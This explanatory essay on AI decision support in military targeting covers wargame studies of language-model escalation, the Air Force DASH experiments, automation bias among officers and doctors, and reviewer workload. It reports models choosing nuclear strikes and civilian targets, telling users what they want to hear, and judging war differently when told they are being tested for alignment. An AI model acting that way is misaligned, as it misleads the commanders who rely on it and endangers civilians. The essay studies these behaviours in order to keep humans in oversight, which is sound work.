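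Eight of the available actions were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Including a peaceful option therefore doesn't ensure that a model seriously considers it. However, Payne's models were playing to win, and an AI staff planner with different instructions might behave differently.

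Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked single questions instead. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios and had each model choose between no escalation, conventional threats or force, and nuclear threats or force. The models chose nuclear threats or use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, but actual use in under 2 per cent.

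GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, and in Payne's it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games. Part of the gap between the two results comes from the number of chances a model has to use them in a game. Even a 2 per cent risk on each turn would lead to at least one use in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. The rest may come from facing an opponent who also escalates, or from Payne's scenarios. A planner that passes a test of single questions may still propose something much more dangerous after a long exchange.

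Elbaum and Panter think users can manage most of this escalation. They repeated part of Rivera's experiment on a small Mistral model. Lowering the randomness setting almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions. Elbaum and Panter call demands to restrict such models premature. Their evidence comes from one small model over ten runs per condition, but it shows that instructions can change how much a model escalates. A careless instruction could therefore make the same model escalate more.

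### Inconsistency and sycophancy

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, with rates from 25 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On 24 per cent of the crisis questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who sees one recommendation can't tell whether the model would make it every time or one time in five.

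Consistency alone isn't reassuring, because the most consistent model, Gemini, also chose nuclear use most often. Turning down the randomness would make a planner repeat its plans, including bad ones. These results also lack a human comparison. Officers asked the same question on five different days might give different answers too. *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, a 2026 paper on geopolitical simulations, notes that systematic comparisons between models and people are still scarce.

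Changing the country the model advised affected its choices more than adding sentences about a threat to that country's survival. The average share of nuclear choices was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This gap could reflect real differences in doctrine, so Jensen and colleagues don't call it bias.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Testers can look for it before deployment, but it can also shape a single plan. If an officer writes that the commander is keen to hit the yard tonight, the model might leave out the option of waiting. Rerunning the same request would not reveal this, because every run would include the officer's remark, so somebody has to change the wording and run it again.

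Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, shows how much one sentence in a prompt can change a model's judgment about war. He asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. He gave each model every combination of high and low values for five factors: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Half of the requests began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

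The added sentence lowered the score for all 20 models and cut the average from 20.7 to 7.3. The strongest factor in the answers was the chance of success for 17 models without the sentence, and civilian deaths for 12 models with it. This shift happened mainly because success and public support counted for less. There was only weak evidence that civilian deaths counted for more.

This shows that the models respond strongly to a hint about which answer would look good, and an eager commander gives a hint of another kind. It isn't a direct test of sycophancy, since the sentence describes an evaluation and doesn't express a wish to go to war, and it doesn't show that the models were being deceptive. Asking the model to explain its answer may not reveal a hint's influence. Chupilkin cites earlier research in which models' explanations left out the cues that had changed their answers.

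### The DASH experiments

In a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, the Air Force has compared plans made with software to plans made by people. Developers watch crews work without the software, build tools over about two weeks, and then test the tools with the crews in simulated battles.

| Round | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Recognising something that may need action | Average decision time fell sevenfold |
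| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matching a weapon to an identified target | Answers in under 10 seconds; 30 times as many options as people alone; similar accuracy |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Writing courses of action | Under 1 minute, against about 19 for people; 97% workable for the best system, 48% for people |
| MASH, reported in June 2026 | Combining tools from earlier rounds | Faster decisions |
| DASH, reported in September 2026 | Running a joint Air Force and Space Force crew | Workload data supported sharing tools across the two services |

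Edwards (2025) reported in *Air Force Completes 1st Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming Experiment* that the task in the first round was what the Air Force calls the "perceived actionable entity" function. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, gave the sevenfold figure to the Dayton Daily News, which published it in *Air Force advances AI tools*.

In the second round, two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* adds that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 per cent. Collins (2026) reports in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* that the tools also ranked their answers by the situation and the commander's intent.

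The third round is the closest to the plan for the yard. Seven teams, six of them from companies, built planning tools, and American, Canadian and British crews tried them. Ohlund says in Henley's release that the systems took risk, fuel, time, force size and routes into account. The 97 per cent is impressive, but it is the best system's result set against a typical human result of 48 per cent. A fair comparison would also include results for the average system and the best human crew.

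The people who ran these tests had an interest in the result. Ohlund's team, which is developing the Air Force's battle management software, led all three rounds in 2025. The 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force's research laboratory, collected data on the crews during the second round. Henley doesn't name the people who judged whether a plan was workable, or say whether they knew which plans came from software. It is also unclear from the phrase "viability and tactical validity" whether a plan could count as valid if it was tactically sound but targeted the wrong building.

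Organisers reported no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output) in the third round. They added weather by hand because the simulation couldn't handle it. An initially sceptical lieutenant came to see some plans as "about 80% solutions" and a useful starting point. Her growing trust may have been justified, but the release gives no figure for how often crews caught the bad plans.

The 2026 rounds have focused more on fitting the tools together. Edwards (2026), in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*, describes two weeks in which operators assessed services from earlier rounds. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reports faster decisions. Ohlund's team ran the September round jointly with the research laboratory. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mainly covers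 that round's joint crews and the effort to move new tools quickly into service.

### More options, and a narrower question

Frost argues that the tools let battle managers consider more options and explore a problem when they would otherwise be struggling to solve it in time. Speed can also give commanders more choice by making plans easier to change. CSET, the Georgetown centre, notes that American forces plan each day's air sorties on a 72-hour timeline and thinks AI could let them revisit that timeline. Staff are reluctant to reopen a plan that took three days to build, but if they could redo it in an hour, they could act on news about the buses that arrived on the last afternoon.

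CSET also finds that the main obstacle is data, because individual units keep much of what such tools need in slides and spreadsheets. A tool without access to those files may omit an aircraft that is free tomorrow, and therefore every option that depends on waiting for it.

More options don't always give the commander more choice. In the second DASH round, each company's system produced solutions at a rate of about 300 per problem. For the yard, a program could generate 300 options by combining 20 units, 5 weapons and 3 times of night. All of them would involve bombing the workshop, because the task is to find ways to destroy a target that has already been identified. The commander would read only the few that the software ranked highest.

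The tools can therefore give commanders more ways to strike while making it less likely that anyone reconsiders whether to strike. A commander would have more control with five plans that make different assumptions about the yard than with 300 that share the same assumption.

### Checks before the plan reaches the commander

Staff can require every plan to list its main assumptions, each with a source, a date and the parts of the plan that depend on it. If the model writes the list unaided, the list may contain harmless ones, such as good weather. A fixed form should require entries on the target's current use, the reason for the deadline, the people present and the weapons left out of the comparison. The reviewer can then start with the assumption that would change the plan most if it were wrong, and check it outside the planning software.

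The next check is to run the request several times, both as written and with one detail changed each time. An officer could remove the deadline, leave out the commander's preference, or mention that the yard may have changed hands. A good planner should respond to the doubt about the yard but not to the commander's preference. Telling the model that it is being tested would be a mistake, given what Chupilkin found.

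Repeated runs also help to find missing options. If a model proposes waiting in 30 per cent of its answers, a single run will miss that option 70 per cent of the time, but five independent runs will all miss it only 17 per cent of the time. Repeated runs won't correct an error in the records, such as an outdated report, because every run uses the same records.

Every set of plans should include one without a strike, worked out in as much detail as the others, because a line reading "do nothing" would be easy to reject. For the yard, this plan would specify which drone keeps watch, how long it stays, what the analysts hope to learn, and the risk that missile trucks leave in the meantime. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their crisis questions, the models chose it in 19 per cent of answers. The alternatives the models proposed often combined listed options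 or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A reviewer could ask the planner directly for a conditional plan, such as one to strike only if a missile truck enters the yard.

Finally, one officer should draft a plan before seeing the model's. The DASH figures suggest that this draft will be slower and quite possibly worse, but comparing the two plans can still reveal disagreements. If the officer would watch the yard for a day and the model would bomb it tonight, they disagree about urgency, which staff couldn't have learned from either plan alone. At 19 minutes each, drafts for 1,000 targets would take more than 300 hours, so a force would probably reserve them for strikes with high expected harm or weak evidence, plus a random sample of the rest. The officer should work from the original reports, because starting from the model's summary will probably mean inheriting its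 assumptions.

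## Approving or refusing the strike

The plan for the walled yard now goes to the officer who can approve or refuse it. If no earlier check found the bus company, this officer may be the last person able to stop the strike before a crew gets the order. Some recommendations will deserve refusal. In Drinkall's simulated wars, for example, every model sometimes chose civilian targets. Researchers have tested how often people reject bad advice from a machine, but very few of their subjects were soldiers.

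### Why a person may approve a bad recommendation

Automation bias can make people act on wrong advice, as when an officer approves the strike because the brief wrongly identifies the yard as a repair depot. It can also make them fail to act because the software gave no warning, as when an officer never asks about civilians. The experiments below measure only the first kind of error.

Reliable software can make the problem worse. After 200 good recommendations, checking the next one seems like a waste of time, and the check would usually find no error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

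Anchoring, the influence of the first answer people see on their later judgement, affects even an officer who distrusts the software. An officer who reads "two expected deaths" and then hears that drivers may sleep in the yard might raise the estimate only to four, when starting from scratch would have led to an estimate of 15.

When several people sign off on a target, each may assume that someone else has checked it. For example, the analyst may rely on the lawyer to object, while the lawyer assumes that the analyst has confirmed the facts. The registry entry for a trial on doctors, reproduced in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists this diffusion of responsibility among the investigators' hypothesized causes of automation bias, along with fatigue and the habit of leaving the thinking to the machine.

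Refusing is also harder for the officer than approving. It may mean writing down a reason, waking a superior and turning back aircraft already in the air. If the target was valid and the missile trucks escape, others will know by morning who refused the strike, whereas a mistaken strike on a bus company may take months to emerge, and many other people will have approved it too. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people usually blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which should make refusing easier. But in a headquarters that counts the targets it strikes, an officer may have to defend refusing rather than approving.

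*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs centre, argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use it and sometimes rely on it too much. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation can also instruct its staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, so an officer who relies on it too much may be following instructions rather than showing a personal bias.

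Algorithm aversion can be just as deadly as over-reliance on automation. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe the opposite problem with Patriot missile batteries in 2003. The organisation relied on the automated settings by default, and two accidents killed three people after the system's automated tracking and identification failed. Telling crews to distrust the system might have saved lives in the Patriot accidents, but not in the Vincennes case.

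### Cadets and civilians at West Point

The experiment closest to a military setting took place in May 2025 at the United States Military Academy at West Point. Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets on identifying aircraft and compared them with 702 people from a 2022 survey in nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some features hidden. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from a supposed team member and could change their answer. The researchers described this team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomized whether the recommendation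 was right.

The fairest comparison of cadets and civilians uses the easier rounds with wrong AI advice, because participants could see enough of the aircraft to tell that the advice was wrong. After adjustment for age, sex, practice score, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it, cadets followed the wrong advice in 8.3 per cent of these rounds (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians in 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3). The study also gives lower figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, but these appear to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

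Even the higher figures understate how persuasive the wrong advice was, because participants whose first answer was already wrong couldn't switch to the wrong answer. The cadets got 77 per cent of their practice answers right. If their first answers in the experiment were equally accurate, wrong advice overturned about 11 per cent of the right ones. The civilians got only 52 per cent right in practice, little better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

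The study's result on algorithm aversion is harder to use. It reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and concludes that people rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. But it counts advice as followed only if the person changed their answer, so a cadet who was right from the start and received matching advice seems to count as having rejected it. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice would have been right in about 258 of them. At 77 per cent accuracy, the cadets would already have had the right answer in about 200 of those 258, and the study counts 229 rejections in all. Most of this "aversion" was therefore probably agreement, and the figure is weak evidence of how often cadets refused help they needed.

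Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference for the civilians. (The study's tables give higher switching rates than its text, but both put the cadets well below the civilians.) Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' confidence was better justified. In this experiment, though, the description did not indicate whether the advice was right. An officer told that a targeting model has passed extensive tests will reasonably relax a little, but will be misled if the tests were poor.

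Cadets followed AI and human advisers about equally often, at 6.5 and 6.1 per cent, so the experiment may partly have measured deference to advice in general.

West Point's training in AI and decision-making may explain the cadets' better result, but Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were less inclined to believe it is more accurate than people. In the statistical model, however, neither knowledge nor attitudes predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets were also volunteers, mostly men, and took part three years after the civilians, by which time chatbots had become common.

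### Two earlier studies of civilians

The 2022 survey covered 9,000 adults. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least AI background changed their answer on an AI's advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think the middle group knows enough to feel confident about AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

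If the same thing happened to one person over time, a short introductory course could make an officer more deferential than no course at all. The survey can't show whether it does, because it compared different people at one time. Changing an answer also wasn't always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. The West Point study found no link between AI background and following wrong advice, but its model tested only for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a rise followed by a fall.

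Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each image marking it as enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to recall how it had been marked. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said it could be wrong, but participants didn't know that its opinions were random.

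In the first experiment, 135 people recruited at a university met the robot in person or as a projection. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of all rounds, but their final answers were right only 53.8 per cent of the time after the robot disagreed. In the second experiment, 423 people online reversed their identification 67.3 per cent of the time when the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. A humanlike manner made little difference, since people still changed their minds 65.1 per cent of the time when the machine only displayed text.

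Participants who kept their first answer had been more sure of it, and those who had first seen civilians were less likely to reverse than those who had first seen enemies. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't resemble real military identification. By design, participants also couldn't look at the marked image again or find out how often the robot was right. The researchers call the result overtrust, but many participants were unsure of their own memory and had been given a partner that seemed competent.

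### Doctors given wrong advice by language models

Neither of these tasks involved a language model explaining its recommendation. Recent trials with doctors do, and they test experts in their own field.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a randomised trial to measure automation bias among doctors using ChatGPT-4o. The results appeared in a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half received the model's ordinary recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. All the doctors could ignore the model.

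The doctors who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the scores average all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three with sound recommendations, the flawed recommendations lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

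Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* that a model's advice can help. They asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each, then showed them a language model's answers with sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, so a rule requiring them to ignore the model would have done more harm than good.

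When the model was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor abandoned their own answer in 2 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the model's answer, and in 15 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of this gap.

The officer reviewing the bus yard is in much the same position as the doctors in those 23 cases. The phrase "repair depot for missile launchers" links to a real report that makes exactly that claim, but the report is out of date.

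Some experts resist bad advice much better. In a randomised trial of an AI tool for examining lung tissue, reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting wrong AI advice caused harm in only 0.2 per cent of readings. Experts can also make too little use of a good model. In a 2024 trial of 50 doctors, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those given a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model may have distrusted it or not known how to use it well.

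### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they count.

| Study | Who decided | How often they gave way | Counted out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets | 8.3% | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | Young civilians | 18.2% | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology doctors | 35% | Questions where the doctor was right and the model wrong |
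| Holbrook and colleagues | A university sample, then a more varied online one | 58%, then 67% | Rounds in which a random adviser disagreed |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | Pathologists | 0.2% | All readings made with AI |

The pathologists' figure, 0.2 per cent of all readings, depends heavily on how often their tool was wrong. If the tool erred in 2 per cent of readings, for example, that figure would be a tenth of the readings in which it could mislead anyone.

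The rest of the variation may depend largely on whether people could check the advice. The cadets had the aircraft and the guide in front of them, the pathologists had the tissue, and Holbrook's participants had only a memory of an image. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. The studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison isn't proof, but it suggests that an officer who can open the original reports on the yard will do better than an equally careful officer who has only a one-page brief.

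All these tasks differ greatly from approving a strike in a command post. Horowitz and Kahn defend surveying the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that ordinary people can stand in for them on such a task. That is reasonable for aircraft, but less so for approving a strike, where an officer weighs a folder of evidence with a lawyer in the room and a superior waiting. The trials with doctors come closer because they involve experts and written reasons, but *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence still comes from written cases. It isn't clear in which direction a real command post would change the results. Knowing that people will die may make officers more careful, while rank, fatigue and the wish to support a colleague may make them more deferential.

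### What the remedies achieve

Recording a judgement before seeing the model's answer should reduce anchoring, but in the West Point, nine-country, drone and dermatology experiments, people always gave their own answer first and many still abandoned it. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both orders improved diagnosis compared with ordinary resources, so the evidence for insisting on one is weak. A written first answer also makes every reversal visible. The officer can then be required to name the evidence that caused the change, and citing the model's different answer wouldn't be enough.

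Explanations have a poor record of protecting people from wrong AI advice. *AI Consilium* also describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that showing doctors the model's reasoning didn't reduce the harm from its biased answers either, although the study's estimates are very imprecise.

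An explanation can also increase misplaced trust. The clearest danger is a source that appears to support a wrong answer, as in the dermatology study. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that explanations can also backfire when they are too simple or too hard to follow, especially for people who know little about AI. The same review found that the most effective designs push users to check the answer themselves. For the yard, a prompt such as "find something from the past month that shows who uses this site" would be more useful than another paragraph on why the model identified it as a depot.

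Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive AI advice, or showing the advice only on request, but they tested neither. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures like these reduced overtrust in a task about planning healthy meals. The result is encouraging, but planning meals is very different from approving a strike. A delay after the advice arrives will help only if the officer has a way to use the time. For example, if the "approve" button is locked for two minutes while the screen shows the same brief, the officer has nothing new to judge.

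A second reviewer may help much less than expected. If one reviewer catches 60 per cent of wrong nominations, two working independently at that rate would together catch 84 per cent. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 35 per cent, together they would catch 58 per cent, slightly less than the one reviewer alone. Even two diligent reviewers will miss the same errors if both read the same brief. It is better to give the second reviewer the original records but not the first reviewer's verdict.

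Trained people can still be misled by AI. The doctors in Qazi's trial lost accuracy despite 20 hours of training. Because every participant was trained, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. Experience helps somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, correct readings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest.

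Training could include practice with the model's actual mistakes, so that officers don't learn only from its successes. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine accidents with cars, airliners and air-defence systems and recommend combining training with better design and procedures. That fits the experimental evidence, since no single remedy discussed here has a large, proven effect on decisions like approving a strike.

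### A test with known-wrong nominations

A force can measure how well its own reviewers perform. For example, it could mix 20 nominations that it knows to be wrong with valid ones in an exercise, and count how many of the 20 the reviewers refuse. If they refuse 18, the catch rate is 90 per cent.

With only 20 cases, that figure is uncertain. The Wilson method, a standard calculation, gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 70 to 97 per cent for the true rate. If 50 of the next 1,000 nominations are wrong, a review that catches 97 per cent of them would let through one or two, while one that catches 70 per cent would let through 15. If the review had caught 180 of 200 wrong nominations, the interval would narrow to about 85 to 93 per cent.

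The type of error also matters. Suppose 15 of the 20 have obvious faults, such as coordinates in the sea, and five depend on outdated records like the one for the bus yard. The reviewers might catch all 15 of the first kind and three of the five others. Their overall score would still be 90 per cent. Their score for the kind of error that would kill the drivers would be 60 per cent, with an interval of about 23 to 88 per cent. Testers should therefore report each kind separately and include enough cases of the most dangerous ones. Reviewers must also be able to discover every error with the records and tools they would have in practice.

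The valid nominations show which reviewers score well only because they refuse many targets, for instance 40 of 80 valid ones. Some valid targets should look doubtful at first but have good evidence behind them. Refusals of those would reveal algorithm aversion, which isn't clear from the West Point figures.

The refusal rate alone is not enough to judge how good a review is. Suppose two headquarters each receive 1,000 nominations, of which 50 are wrong, and each refuses 50. At the first, reviewers find 45 of the wrong nominations and refuse five valid targets by mistake. At the second, reviewers refuse 50 more or less at random to show that they are paying attention, and catch only two or three of the wrong ones. Both have a refusal rate of 5 per cent, but the first lets five wrong nominations through and the second lets through 47 or 48. Similarly, a headquarters might refuse nothing because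 its analysts are excellent or because nobody really reviews their nominations.

Reviewers should give a reason for each refusal, since someone who rejects the bus yard because of bad weather hasn't found the error. Testers should also track what happens after a refusal. If a superior overrules it without looking at the evidence, or the software puts the same yard back in the queue an hour later, the reviewer noticed the mistake but had no power to stop the strike.

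A good score shows that these reviewers can find these kinds of error under the conditions of the exercise. It doesn't show how many real nominations are wrong, and it applies to a real operation only if reviewers have as much time for each target as they had in the exercise.

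## Setting the pace and the number of reviewers

A commander, or a politician above the commander, decides how many targets forces will strike in a day and how many people will check them. Those two numbers largely determine how long reviewers can spend on each target. If the number of targets doubles and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers have half as much time for each target, however careful they are.

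### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about how few people AI targeting needs comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. That cell drew on more than 2,000 people and is widely seen as the most efficient in American history.

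Probasco doesn't give the numbers behind the comparison, such as how many targets each cell handled and how many it got wrong. The study focuses on how the corps built the software and omits operational details because American forces still use Maven. The exercises ended with live fire at practice targets. They can show that 20 people can process targets quickly, but not whether those people would notice a bus company in an old army depot, unless the scenario included one. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) dates the achievement to 2022 and describes it more broadly, as 20 people doing targeting work that had required 2,000.

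Army leaders hoped to go further and have firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If one 20-person cell made all of them, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

The saving in staff could still be real, because much of the old work involved no judgement about targets. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran Project Maven at the start, said in an interview cited by CSIS that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Taken literally, those figures mean that a target needing 100 minutes of work got 3 minutes of analysis. If software cuts the gathering to 7 minutes, staff could analyse the target for 30 minutes and still finish in 37. Or they could keep the 3 minutes of analysis and get through ten targets in the original 100 minutes. The commander's demand for targets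 will probably decide which happens.

### Targets processed, proposed and struck

Accounts of the war in Iran often conflate the number of targets that software processed, the number proposed for attack, and the number commanders approved. These numbers can differ because some processed targets may never be proposed, and commanders may refuse some that are.

The journalist Katrina Manson reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). The claim of a fivefold rise may well come from one anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. CSIS cites Manson's book, in which the official says that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. "Process" could mean anything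 from labelling a truck to completing a target folder. The figure is also a capacity, which forces may never have used in full. By Central Command's count, American forces took ten days to strike more than 5,000 targets (Mobility Engineering Technology, *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*).

Figures for proposals are much harder to find. A Central Command spokesperson told Manson that the command uses AI to generate "points of interest". Manson told Utah Public Radio (2026) that this is military language for everything before a decision to target. With Maven's help, the 18th Airborne Corps sent Ukraine 70 points of interest on some days in 2022 and 267 on the busiest, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). For Iran, NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026) reports more than 1,000 "strike options"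 from Maven on the first day and about 900 strikes in 12 hours. The "options" may just be another name for the targets struck, so these figures don't show that commanders accepted nearly everything the software offered.

The count of targets struck on the first day has better support. New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury* reported that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put it at more than 1,000 in 24 hours. The Jerusalem Post (2026) took slightly lower totals from Central Command's updates: 900 after one day, 1,200 after two and 1,700 after three. Fresh Air (2026), the American radio programme, attributed the first thousand to the United States and Israel together, whereas CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* counts over 1,000 targets struck by the United States and over 750 by Israel. The American total was probably close to 1,000. After the tenth day,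 the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day.

It is less clear how much of this AI made possible. CSIS's explainer on Maven describes the first day as ten times what forces could do before they had the system. But NDTV quotes Admiral Cooper as saying the opening was double the scale of the one in Iraq in 2003. If he meant targets, forces without Maven had already managed about half as many, not a tenth. Manson says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that the first day's thousand "doesn't have to be because of AI". The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on how Maven had performed in the war.

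Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, repeats the Pentagon's claim about 2,000 targets in 96 hours and reports that officials used Maven to "identify and bomb" them. But according to the CSIS assessment, American forces worked from Central Command's long-standing target list on the first day. For many of those sites, "identify" probably meant finding them again long after analysts had nominated them.

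### Minutes for each target

The Pentagon hasn't said how many people reviewed targets for the war in Iran, so any calculation has to assume a number. Suppose 20 people, as many as in the corps's whole cell, each spend one 12-hour shift a day only reviewing targets. Together they have 14,400 minutes a day.

| Targets a day | Minutes for each with 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 30 minutes each |
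|---|---|---|
| 300 | 48 | 13 |
| 500 | 28.8 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 42 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 209 |

Half an hour might be enough to open the reports behind a target, compare an old picture with a new one and search a public map. If a proper check takes that long, 20 people can do 480 a day. With 1,000 targets a day, the commander can have 480 checked properly and the rest not at all, or have every target checked in about half the time. The shorter check will probably leave out whatever takes longest, such as phoning the analysts who follow the town where the target is. At 5,000 targets a day, fewer than one in ten would get the full half-hour.

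These numbers are best-case estimates. If meals and handovers take two hours of each shift, checking 1,000 targets takes 50 reviewers instead of 42. If two people also check each target independently, it takes 100.

This calculation doesn't apply to the first day in Iran, because staff can review a target long before anyone strikes it. If the same 20 people had spent six months preparing 1,000 targets, they would have had about 43 hours of staff time for each. A high number of strikes in one day is therefore weak evidence that reviewers rushed.

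But old reviews go out of date, as the entry for the school in Minab did, and in that case the last preparations were compressed into days. A force that wants to recheck a prepared list needs time just before the attack. Over two days, 20 reviewers working 12 hours a day have 28,800 minutes. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets uses 10,000 of them. If 100 targets look odd and each needs another three hours, that uses 18,000 more. The total of 28,000 minutes barely fits into two days and wouldn't fit into one.

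Reviewing targets can be harder later in a campaign, even though forces strike fewer of them. According to the CSIS assessment, Central Command probably added targets more slowly once the original list ran out, because staff have to identify and validate each new one. With 400 new targets a day, 20 reviewers would have 36 minutes for each, compared with a possible 43 hours for a target prepared over six months.

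### Why commanders want speed

Some targets leave before anyone can hit them. In Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), the US Army officer Matthew Fecteau recalls that Iraqi Scud launchers in 1991 fired and moved off before American forces could strike. Suppose a missile truck stops for 20 minutes to launch. If staff need 10 minutes to identify it and a weapon needs 8 to arrive, the person approving the strike has 2 minutes to decide. Software that identifies the truck in 1 minute would leave 11. In this case, faster software gives the person more time to judge, provided the force doesn't use the extra minutes for more targets.

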